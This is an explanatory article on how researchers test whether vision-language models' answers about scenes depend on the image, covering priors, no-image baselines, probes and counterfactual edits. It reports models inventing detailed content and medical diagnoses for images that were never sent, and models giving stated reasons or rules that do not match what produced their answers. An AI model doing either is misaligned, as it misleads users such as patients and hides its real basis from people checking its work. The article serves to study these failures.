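# Testing whether vision models' conclusions about a scene follow from the image

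## What does it mean for a model's reading of a scene to follow from the image?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text, usually a question, and answers in text. People ask VLMs about scene properties, which are facts about the pictured world, such as where the light comes from, what a counter is made of, how large a dog is, or whether a clock hangs on the wall. A model can answer correctly by using the relevant pixels or by relying on what such scenes usually contain. For example, kitchen counters in photographs are often stone, so a model that answers "stone" for every kitchen will score well without using the grain or gloss of any particular counter.

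Researchers test which of these two routes a model took by removing the image, changing the one detail that should settle the question, or reading the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute before it answers. Every such test requires some idea of which conclusions the image supports, and an image supports fewer than it seems to.

### Why one image fits many scenes

A pixel records luminance, the amount of light reaching the camera from one patch of the scene. For a matte surface, luminance is the product of the illumination falling on the patch and its reflectance, the share of that light the surface sends back:

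L = E × R

A pixel with luminance 0.4 could show a pale wall with reflectance 0.8 under illumination 0.5, or a mid-grey wall with reflectance 0.5 under illumination 0.8, and we can't tell which from the pixel alone. The same ambiguity arises throughout a photograph when a program splits it into a reflectance layer and a shading layer. As *Texture-aware Intrinsic Image Decomposition with Model- and Learning-based Priors* (2025) points out, one can always raise the shading, lower the reflectance to match, and get another valid split.

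Shape is another unknown. A matte surface receives light in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the lamp, so a wall turned 60 degrees away from a lamp of strength 1 receives 0.5. The pale wall in the example might therefore face a weak lamp directly or a strong one at an angle. *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading* (2020) criticises earlier methods for treating shading as a kind of image in its own right, when it results from a shape and a pattern of light.

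Size has the same problem. A toy car one metre away casts the same outline as a real car thirty times as long and thirty metres away. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, a review of human vision, describe a curved patch that could be a sharply curved cylinder seen from high up, a flatter one seen from lower down, or a hollow one seen from another viewpoint. They add that different materials can produce the same image, and that one material, such as polished silver, looks drastically different from one room to the next.

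Context removes some of this freedom. If two patches lie under the same light and one is four times as bright, it has four times the reflectance. But the reflectances could be 80% and 20%, or 20% and 5%, so something else has to fix the scale.

### What a prior may contribute

That something is a prior: what a model expects before it looks, learned from text or from earlier images. Using one isn't cheating. Kersten and colleagues describe human perception itself as a trade-off between prior and evidence, governed by Bayes' theorem:

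p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)

The last term is the prior. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability of this image if a given scene were the true one. Multiplying the two for each possible scene, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the probability of each scene given the image. One example of a prior is people's assumption that light comes from above when they judge bumps and hollows from shading. Two studies that the review cites found that the preferred direction is above and to the left, and nobody has convincingly explained why.

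Suppose white walls are nine times as common as grey ones, and a photograph contains a cue that is 30 times more likely if the wall is grey than if it is white. The cue might be the wall's brightness next to a sheet of white paper. Multiplying the prior odds of grey to white, 1 to 9, by 30 gives 30 to 9, so the probability that the wall is grey is 30/39, or about 77%. A model that still answers "white" has given the cue too little weight or failed to detect it.

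If a weaker cue is only five times as likely if the wall is grey as if it is white, the odds of grey to white are 5 to 9, and white remains the better answer, at 64%. Answering "white" is then not a mistake, even for photographs where the wall turns out to be grey. But the model's confidence in white should still drop from 90% to 64%. To detect that drop, a test must record the model's probabilities, not just its final answer.

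The diagnosis also assumes that the model has the right prior. A model trained on pictures in which white walls outnumber grey ones 99 to 1 would give grey a probability of only 30/129, or 23%, even if it weighed the strong cue perfectly. It would therefore answer "white", as would a model that ignored the cue. A single answer can't distinguish an exaggerated prior from a neglected cue, which is one reason to vary the evidence and see how the answer changes.

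An observer that meets the Bayesian standard has the best record on average but can still be wrong about a given image. Kersten and colleagues note that even an ideal observer may "see" illusions. In their account, the best answer also depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be, so the most probable scene isn't always the one to act on.

### Correctness, dependence and the stated reason

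Whether an answer is correct therefore doesn't establish whether the model used the image. Three questions need to be considered separately: whether the answer is correct, whether it depends on the relevant evidence, and whether the model's stated reason is the one that produced the answer. The answer to any one of these can be "no" when the answer to the other two is "yes".

A model can use the evidence in an image, report that use accurately, and still give the wrong answer. For example, a photograph might show a dent in a metal sheet, lit by a lamp below it. The upper part of the dent is bright, just as the upper part of a bump would be under a ceiling lamp. The model answers "a bump" and gives the bright upper edge as its reason. Flipping the shading also flips the answer, so the model did use the evidence it cited.

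A model shown a picture of a yellow banana might answer "yellow, because bananas usually are". The answer is correct and the stated reason is the real one, but the answer doesn't depend on the image, since the model still says "yellow" when the banana is recoloured blue. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports similar behaviour on classic visual illusions, where many models kept the same response after the researchers changed the visual evidence. High scores on the unaltered illusions may therefore reflect memorised templates. By the paper's criterion, a reliable model changes its answer when an edit reverses the facts and keeps it when an edit leaves them alone.

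A model can answer correctly, and base its answer on the image, yet give a reason that the answer doesn't depend on. Suppose a model correctly says that the light comes from the left, and its answer changes to match when someone moves the cast shadows. Its explanation cites a highlight on a vase, but painting out the highlight doesn't change the answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) describes something close to this in models trained to include visual material in their written reasoning. The visual material was often inaccurate even though the answer was right, and corrupting it left accuracy almost unchanged.

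In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) coloured a measured share of each object's pixels in line drawings and asked five VLMs what colour the object was. They also asked each model what share of the pixels must be red for the object to count as red. In one example, GPT-5-mini stated a threshold of 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". It broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with a strong usual colour, so the stated rule did not govern those answers. The answers' dependence on the image was also in doubt, because four of the five models named a colour in 15–25% of cases when the drawing of a familiar object contained none. They never did so for plain shapes, which have no usual colour. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did so for either kind of drawing.

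Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, offer a simple causal explanation of how a model's answer can fail to follow from its written reasoning. The model's internal state can lead directly to the answer, with the written reasoning serving only to justify it afterward. Many evaluations instead assume that the model derives its answer from what it writes. They found that some answers were correct even though the reasoning misdescribed the image, and that others were wrong after reasoning that described it well.

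Researchers use the word "faithful" for different things, which causes some of the confusion here. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates input faithfulness (whether the output reflects what the user supplied) from reasoning faithfulness (whether the written steps reflect the model's internal process). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, which convinces people whether or not it is accurate. An answer is faithful to the image when it depends, in the right way, on the image evidence that bears on the question. The answer about the dent meets that definition, unlike the answer about the banana.

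### How a VLM gets from pixels to an answer

Dependence can break at several points inside a model. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, serves as a typical example.

The image must first be a size the model accepts. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the original Qwen-VL shrank or stretched every image to 448 × 448 pixels. This could erase a thin shadow in a large photograph. Its successors accept varying sizes.

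Next the model cuts the image into square patches, 16 pixels on a side in Qwen3-VL. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes the standard procedure. The model flattens each patch into a list of numbers (16 × 16 × 3 = 768 for a colour image), multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds information about the patch's position. The vision encoder, usually a transformer, then updates these vectors over many layers. Each layer can update a patch's vector using information from every other patch, so the vector for a bit of wall can come to include information about a lamp across the room. Smaller patches preserve finer detail but require more computation. If the encoder fails to record a cue, later parts of the model can't recover it.

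A small network called the connector translates the encoder's output into visual tokens, which are vectors of the kind the language model takes as input. In Qwen3-VL, it also compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token count for an image of 896 × 896 pixels as 896 × 896 / (16 × 16 × 4) = 784, so each token covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) treats the connector as a place where visual detail may be permanently lost. Qwen3-VL partly bypasses the connector with DeepStack, which feeds features from several depths of the encoder into several layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that these extra features share the grid and token count of the main ones, so they don't increase the resolution, whereas the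 original DeepStack design did add tokens at higher resolution.

The visual tokens then enter the language model's input beside the words of the question, and the model treats them, in the account that *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gives of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, like the vectors for any other token. (Some other designs keep them apart and let the language model consult them through dedicated layers.) The model writes its answer one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on the earlier text and the visual tokens v:

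p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

This formula doesn't require the answer to depend on v. If the question is "What colour is the banana?", "yellow" is very likely from the text alone, and a language model has had an enormous amount of text to learn that from.

Evidence in an image may never reach the visual tokens, or it may reach them and go unused. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) calls these representation failures and utilisation failures, and finds that utilisation failures are the main bottleneck in two VLMs across three attributes. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested for information about surface slant using a linear probe, a simple predictor trained on a model's activations. The probe recovered a surface's slant relative to the line of sight from the visual tokens with an R² of 0.988, where 1 would be perfect, but the VLMs' own answers about slant were poor. A successful probe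 shows that the information was available, but not that the model had any means of using it.

Pure vision models have no language component. A classifier built on a vision transformer sends one summary vector to a final layer that gives each class a score. Other networks output a map, such as the one used in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026), which predicts surface colour at every pixel. These models don't output reasons, so the question about stated reasons doesn't apply to them, and their priors come from images and labels instead of prose. Image generators work in the opposite direction, typically from a text prompt to pixels. Their output contains no claim about a scene that a researcher could mark right or wrong, but a researcher can check whether the shadows in the finished picture are consistent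 with one another, or look for scene properties in the activations during generation.

### Scoring the answers

Many tests of scene properties use a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), in which the model must pick one of two options, such as "left" or "right" for the direction of the light. Guessing scores 50% on average, so any result should be compared with that chance level. On a test of only 100 questions, random guessing will score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 57% is little evidence that a model is doing better than chance. A model may also favour whichever option comes first, so careful testers ask each question in both orders.

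Unequal classes cause a bigger problem. Suppose that the light comes from the left in 90 of 100 photographs and from the right in the other 10. A model that always answers "left" is right 90% of the time, so it can score higher than a model that uses the shadows but makes mistakes.

| Model | Correct of 90 "left" | Correct of 10 "right" | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "left" | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
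| Uses shadows | 72 | 8 | 80% | 80% |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless model higher. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class, puts it at chance, since (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. Balanced accuracy gives no credit for a constant answer, but a model that answers "yellow" for every banana and "green" for every cucumber can still have excellent balanced accuracy without using the image.

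### What counts as the right answer

All of these scores compare a model's answer with some ground truth, and an audit can choose pixel values, physical scene parameters or human judgments. Edward Adelson's checker-shadow picture, reproduced in UNSW's *From pixels to surfaces*, shows why the choice matters. Two squares on a chequerboard, one in the open and one in the shadow of a cylinder, have identical luminance, yet viewers see the first as dark and the second as light. The correct answer to "Are these squares the same shade?" is yes if the question is about the pixels and no if it is about the board. Vision scientists distinguish the proximal stimulus, which is the pattern of light on the retina, from the distal stimulus, which is the surfaces and illumination that produce it (Blakeslee and McCourt, 2015, *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*).

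Human judgments agree with the physical scene in that example, at least about which square is lighter. In other cases they fall between matching a surface's reflectance and matching the light that reaches the eye, and Heidari-Gorji and colleagues use an index that measures where. They draw on virtual-reality experiments in which people memorised a grey toy lizard under neutral light and then picked its match from five lizards under coloured light. One candidate (R) had the same reflectance as the original. Another (T) sent the eye the same light as the original had under neutral light. The index is the distance from T to the chosen match divided by the distance from T to R, so choosing T scores 0% and choosing R scores 100%. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues then gave their network the same task and compared it with people rather than with the physical answer.

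Pixel values are exact and easy to obtain, and they suit questions about the picture itself, such as how much of a drawing is red. Physical parameters suit questions about the world. Rendering software supplies them exactly, because somebody had to set the lamp and the paint before the image existed, but an ordinary photograph rarely comes with a record of either. Human judgments are the natural reference when a model is supposed to see as people do, but they contain errors. Nemitz and colleagues asked participants at the start how much of an object must be coloured for it to count as coloured, and the average answer was about 60%. The same participants then began calling objects coloured at about 33%, apparently because they overestimated how much colour was there. Annotators who label photographs have priors too. If they write "white" for a grey wall because walls are usually white, a model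 with the same habit will be scored as correct.

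## How much can a model answer without the image?

The simplest way to find out whether a question needs its image is to ask it without one. A model's score on the questions alone is its no-image baseline. Suppose a VLM answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the photographs and 60 without them. The wording of the questions, general knowledge and luck were enough for 60 correct answers. Something in the photographs accounts for the gain of 20, but we can't tell from the scores what it was.

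The scores also don't show that the model ignored the photographs on the other 60 questions. A model asked for the colour of a banana may answer "yellow" from learned associations when it has no photograph, but read the colour from the pixels when it has one. A model may also decline to answer without an image, then rely on learned associations when given one.

A tester also has to choose whether to leave the image out, send a blank picture in its place, or tell the model that the image is missing. These methods can give very different baselines.

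### Describing images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models as plain text, without the images or any mention that they were missing. There were ten questions in each of 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays to satellite views. A typical question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 judged the replies and counted a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

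The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the categories, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

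In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, falsely stating that an image was attached. The test therefore measured what the model invents when the user misleads it. Diagnoses of disease far outnumbered normal findings, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common. Models pointed out missing images more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through their programming interfaces, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

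A mirage rate measures how often a model fails to say that it has no image. This matters a lot if a patient's upload fails, but the rate doesn't measure how the model uses an image it does receive. GPT-5 judged its own replies as well as those of the other models. The rates are for models from 2025.

### Benchmark scores without images

The second part of the study bears more directly on vision tests. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos, and divided one accuracy by the other:

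mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The models averaged between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ran from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

These percentages overstate how much the models can answer without the images, because the formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists here of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and 50% by guessing at random without them would have a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%.

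Chance is lower on multiple-choice benchmarks, so a high score there is less likely to come from guessing. The table covers three of them: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). Guessing would score about 20% on the first two, which offer up to five options, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which the researchers describe as having four. The no-image percentages are calculated from the researchers' counts of correct answers.

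| Benchmark | Model | No image | With image | With image, cleaned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
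| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Every score without images is well above chance, so the text alone contains a good deal of information about the answers. But the paper also claims that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every pairing of model and benchmark, and these counts contradict that. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The claim and the counts may come from separate runs.

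Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which suggests that the model had learned patterns typical of that benchmark or had seen some of its questions in training. To test how well a model could do from such patterns alone, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with no vision, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence against using ReXVQA as a test of vision, but it isn't evidence that the larger models answered in the same way, since the small model was trained specifically on that benchmark's wording.

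The wording of the prompt also affects the baseline. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers suspect that a model answering as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly, but they say this remains to be tested. The prompt with the warning also asked the model for its reasons, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. Whatever the cause, testers who ask a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

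The last column of the table shows a proposed remedy called B-Clean. It deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, then retests the models on the remaining questions with images. Only 23% to 26% of the questions remained, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

Luck explains part of that shrinkage. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. It also deletes questions that a model would have answered from the image if it had seen it. The remaining questions are a biased sample because every model answered them wrong without the image. Any of these models would score zero if it ignored the images and repeated its text-only answers. GPT-5.1's 67.1% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro is therefore good evidence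 that it uses the images there. Its 15.4% on MicroVQA is harder to interpret, since the remaining questions may be difficult.

### Labelling individual answers

Benchmark averages don't show whether the model used the image for a particular answer. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to label single answers by running each question with and without the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said that it couldn't see one or that it was unsure because the image was missing. They excluded cases as ambiguous if the model described a nonexistent image but its answer or wording differed between the runs.

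They then tested whether a linear probe could predict the label from the model's activations while the image was present. To stop the probe from relying on the topic, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for cases where the label changed between versions. Each case gave them two answers, one with each label, to nearly the same question about the same image.

On the VQA-RAD pairs, the probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, where guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier given only the words of the answers scored 62% and 59%. The activations therefore seem to contain something about the label that the words don't. The margin was small elsewhere. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen's probe scored 58% and the word classifier 55%. With all labelled answers instead of matched pairs, the word classifier beat Qwen's linear probe on all three benchmarks.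 Some samples were also tiny, with only 18 paired examples for Ovis on MedXpertQA.

A second probe did far better, reaching 97% and 96% on the VQA-RAD pairs. It used the difference between the model's activations with and without the image. But the label also came from comparing those two runs. If the model wrote "I cannot see an image" in the run without the image, its activations would reflect that sentence, and the probe could score well just by detecting it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model used the image when it had one.

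The label has the same weakness as the no-image baseline. A model that reads "yellow" from a banana's pixels is labeled "mirage-like" if it would also have answered "yellow" without the image. A model that responds that there is no image is labeled "non-mirage-like", even if it ignores images when it has them. Within a matched pair, rephrasing the question may only have changed whether the model detected that the image was missing.

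The researchers tried two other labelling rules but dropped them because the probes predicted their labels less well. This is a risky way to choose a rule, since the labels that are easiest to predict may not be the most accurate. A direct check would alter the image so that the right answer changes, and see whether "mirage-like" answers stay the same more often than the others.

Ben-Levi and colleagues call their label a heuristic and their evidence correlational. They also propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They measured how much the text helps with a quantity called the Prior Harnessing Index:

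PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so reading the question multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3 on a typical item, assuming natural logarithms. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so reading the question made the correct answer less likely. The text of VQA-RAD questions evidently helps Ovis little, but that doesn't show that the model forms an imaginary scan instead. The researchers leave that as a hypothesis.

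### Estimating an object's size from one photograph

An object's real-world size is a good test case because a single photograph rarely determines it, so a model has to combine clues such as the kind of object, its appearance and nearby objects. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ill-Posed by Design* that this makes size more revealing than an easier task. When each of several clues is enough to give the answer, removing one may not change the model's answer even if the model was using it.

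They took 70 photographs of cluttered everyday scenes and measured the objects in them with a tape, which gave 331 questions about dimensions from 0.8 to 245 cm. A second, larger set has 10,482 questions about nine kinds of object from Objectron, a Google collection of videos with 3D measurements. Their main score, Acc@10%, is the share of estimates ŷ that fall within 10% of the true size y:

|ŷ − y| / y ≤ 0.1

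For a microwave 30 cm tall, any answer from 27 to 33 cm counts as correct.

Twelve open-weight VLMs answered the questions with the photographs, and ChatGPT 5.5 answered them without any images. On the cluttered scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 scored 36.9%, higher than every open VLM, though it is also a stronger language model. The best two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each scored 30.8%, and the weakest scored 6.0%. One person who estimated all the sizes from the photographs scored 39.3%. So knowing how big things usually are was enough for a model to score almost as well as that person.

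This comparison can't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the model's knowledge. ChatGPT 5.5 may know more about the usual sizes of objects, and the researchers didn't test it with the photographs. Its lead over the two best VLMs is only about 20 questions out of 331. On the Objectron set, those two VLMs scored higher, at 38.9% and 43.6% against 32.4% for ChatGPT 5.5.

Comparing each model's scores with and without the photographs is more informative. Without them, Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 30.8% to 20.8% and Qwen3.5-397B from 30.8% to 24.8%, so the photographs helped both models. LLaVA-v1.6, a smaller and older model, scored 13.6% with the photographs and 14.0% without them.

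Meivar and colleagues tested which parts of the photograph helped by hiding everything except a chosen region behind uniform grey. They showed the object alone, the object with a 50-pixel ring around it, a different object from the same photograph, or a random rectangle as large as the object. They asked the same question each time. The table gives Acc@10% for four of the models. Its full-photograph scores differ slightly from the overall scores.

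| What the model was shown | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3.5-397B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-v1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 20.8% | 24.8% | 10.9% | 14.0% |
| Full photo | 30.7% | 30.4% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| Object only | 33.0% | 23.7% | 10.6% | 3.3% |
| Object and ring | 31.6% | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% |
| Wrong object | 11.1% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Random patch | 17.0% | 13.7% | 10.6% | 1.5% |

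Showing the wrong object had the clearest effect. It lowered accuracy reliably in eight of the 12 models, and by about 20 points in Qwen3-VL-235B. A model that relied only on the word "microwave" in the question would have given the same answer whichever object it saw. The result doesn't show whether the models responded to the object's shape, its texture or something else that differs between objects.

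Six models did better with the object by itself than with a random patch. Adding the ring helped five, by at most 6.7 points. The experiment didn't test the surroundings with the object removed, so it doesn't show how well a model would do from the countertop and cupboards alone.

When the researchers sent Qwen3.5-397B a plain grey picture instead of no picture, its score fell from 24.8% to 4.8% on the cluttered scenes and from 30.3% to 1.2% on Objectron. The grey picture evidently disrupted the model's answers in a way that leaving the image out did not, and the same effect may explain some of the drop under any grey mask. The random patch is a useful control here because it has just as much grey.

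The next test enlarged the isolated object to 1.4 times its original size or shrank it to 0.6 times. A model that judged real size by the number of pixels should give estimates 1.4/0.6 = 2.33 times as large for the enlarged version as for the shrunken one. None did. Enlarging the object left the median estimate unchanged in all 12 models. Shrinking it clearly lowered the estimates in only two, Gemma3-4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, by a median of 20% and 17%. Keeping the same estimate is reasonable because, without the background, a larger outline could equally mean a closer camera. Still, five models lost between about 3 and 6 points of accuracy when the object shrank, which suggests that the change affected their answers.

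The last test concerned perspective. The researchers warped the whole photograph as a poor lens would, moving each point from distance r from the centre to

r′ = r(1 + kr²), with k = 0.15 or −0.15

Straight edges bend under this warp, which should reduce the accuracy of a model that works out scale from converging lines. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost accuracy reliably in both directions, by 3.5 and 5.3 points. Eight models showed no clear change in either direction. Meivar and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of scene geometry, but the warp is mild. At r = 0.5 it moves a point by less than 4%, and an object near the centre keeps almost the same size relative to its neighbours, so a model could still use those neighbours to judge scale with little loss of accuracy.

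### Throwing away part of the image

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) deleted some of an image's visual tokens at random before they reached the language model, instead of removing the whole image. It used 300 yes/no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture. With 75% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about three points of accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with 25% deleted than with none deleted.

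This could mean that the models barely need the image, but a model that relies on it fully may also tolerate losing most of the image tokens, because images are redundant. If a bus covers 20 tokens, the chance that randomly deleting 75% of the tokens removes all 20 is about 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. For a fork that covers four tokens, it is about 32%. Even if all four are deleted, the remaining tokens may carry some information about the fork, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, so they went on to alter the pixels themselves.

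Blacking out three quarters of the picture lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 95% to 77%. That drop understates how much worse the model became at recognizing objects that were present, because about half of the questions concern absent objects, for which "no" is the right answer however much of the picture is black. In a version that also allowed the answer "unknown", the model still rejected 97% of absent objects but confirmed only 59% of those present, down from 93%.

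The study's "no image" condition used a completely black picture, and most of the models answered "no" to practically every question about it. Those answers correctly describe a black picture, so we can't tell from the resulting score of about 50% what the models would have answered from the text alone.

To answer the redundancy objection, a tester should make two versions of each picture, one with the region containing the object removed and a matched control with an equally large region removed elsewhere. The tester should make both deletions before the image reaches the vision encoder and fill the gaps with plausible background so that no outline remains. If the model relies on the object, removing it should change many "yes" answers to "no", while removing the other region should change few.

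Lan and colleagues ran part of this test. When they blacked out only the object's pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" in 90% of cases, down from 96%. But the black shape can reveal what the object was. Covering the object's whole bounding box removed the shape and lowered the figure to 74%, while the figure for Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 93% to 44%. There was no comparison with an equally large box elsewhere in the picture, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the object and how much from adding a large black rectangle.

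A "yes" after the object is covered may also be a reasonable guess, since a table laid with plates and knives probably has forks. If so, the model should be less sure of its answer, and it was. The average log-odds of "yes" against "no" fell from 4.56 (about 96 to 1) with the full picture to 1.14 (about 3 to 1) with the box covered.

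## Does the answer change when the evidence in the image changes?

A counterfactual image is a picture edited so that the correct answer changes while the rest of the picture stays the same. It replaces evidence, whereas covering part of a picture removes it. If a photograph shows a dog with four legs and an edited copy shows the same dog with five, a model that counts the legs should answer "four" and then "five", while a model that relies on what dogs usually have will answer "four" both times.

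The two versions need separate scores because an average can hide whether a model responds to the edit. Over 100 such pairs, a model that always answers "four" gets every original right and every altered image wrong, so it averages 50%. A model that counts correctly half the time on both versions also averages 50%, although it often responds to the edit. The two models differ in the share of pairs for which they get both answers right, which is 0% for the model that always answers "four" and about 25% for the one that sometimes counts correctly, if its mistakes fall at random.

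An unchanged answer is informative only if the edit is well designed. The edit should alter a single factor, so moving a cast shadow to test a model's judgment of light direction shouldn't also darken the wall. People must be able to see the change, because otherwise it may have been too small for the model to detect. The test also needs matched controls. One control is an equally large edit that doesn't affect the correct answer, such as recolouring the dog's coat when the question is how many legs it has, because a model may change its answer after any disturbance. Another control sets the same visual task without the familiar subject, such as counting five fence posts, because a model that can't count to five will fail on a five-legged dog whatever its prior about dogs' legs.

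Editing can also leave traces that reveal the answer. If every image of a five-legged dog was edited and no image of a four-legged dog was, a classifier can learn to recognise those traces without using the legs.

### Extra legs and altered logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues applied the method to seven kinds of subject in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw 91 animals from the side and add a leg to each, which gave them 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They kept only images that showed the extra leg clearly. They also altered shoe and car logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They used code to draw flags with a star or stripe too many or too few, opening chess positions with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or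 column. They made each picture in three sizes, for 1,392 images in all.

Five VLMs answered neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and all five had scored 100% on a set of unaltered images.

| Subject | Mean accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12% |
| Shoe and car logos | 6.13% |
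| Flags | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% |
| Mean of the seven | 17.05% |

The illusions raise the mean because their questions have yes/no answers and half of their images are unaltered, and the models scored about what guessing would give. Without the illusions, the mean is 11.4%. The models gave the usual answer, such as "four" for the number of legs on a dog, 75.70% of the time. Their answers were also consistent. When the researchers ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times, the most frequent answer to a question accounted for 93% of the runs on average.

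The perfect scores on unaltered images show that the models knew the subjects, but not that they could count the parts. A model that can't count 19 closely spaced lines can still answer "19" for a Go board it recognises, but it will fail when a line is missing. If it can't count the lines, falling back on the usual number is a reasonable use of a prior. To rule out an inability to count, a tester would ask the model to count as many lines on an unfamiliar board. Leg counts are better evidence because there are so few legs to count, and 94.14% of the wrong answers about legs matched the animal's normal number. Some of the changes may still be hard to notice, since people working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark.

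The results on patterned grids are harder to explain by memory. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model could have memorised them. The number of dots or tally marks rises towards the centre, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. In tests on these grids, 43.45% of answers gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. The models may have relied on the pattern in the rest of the image, or they may have read the wrong cell.

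Removing the background raised mean accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. Vo and colleagues infer that the background prompts the models to give the usual answer. But they also cropped some images, which makes the relevant detail larger, and redrew others, so the background wasn't the only thing that changed. The share of usual answers fell by 40.58 points, about twice the gain in accuracy. So when the models stopped giving the usual number, on balance they gave another wrong number about half the time.

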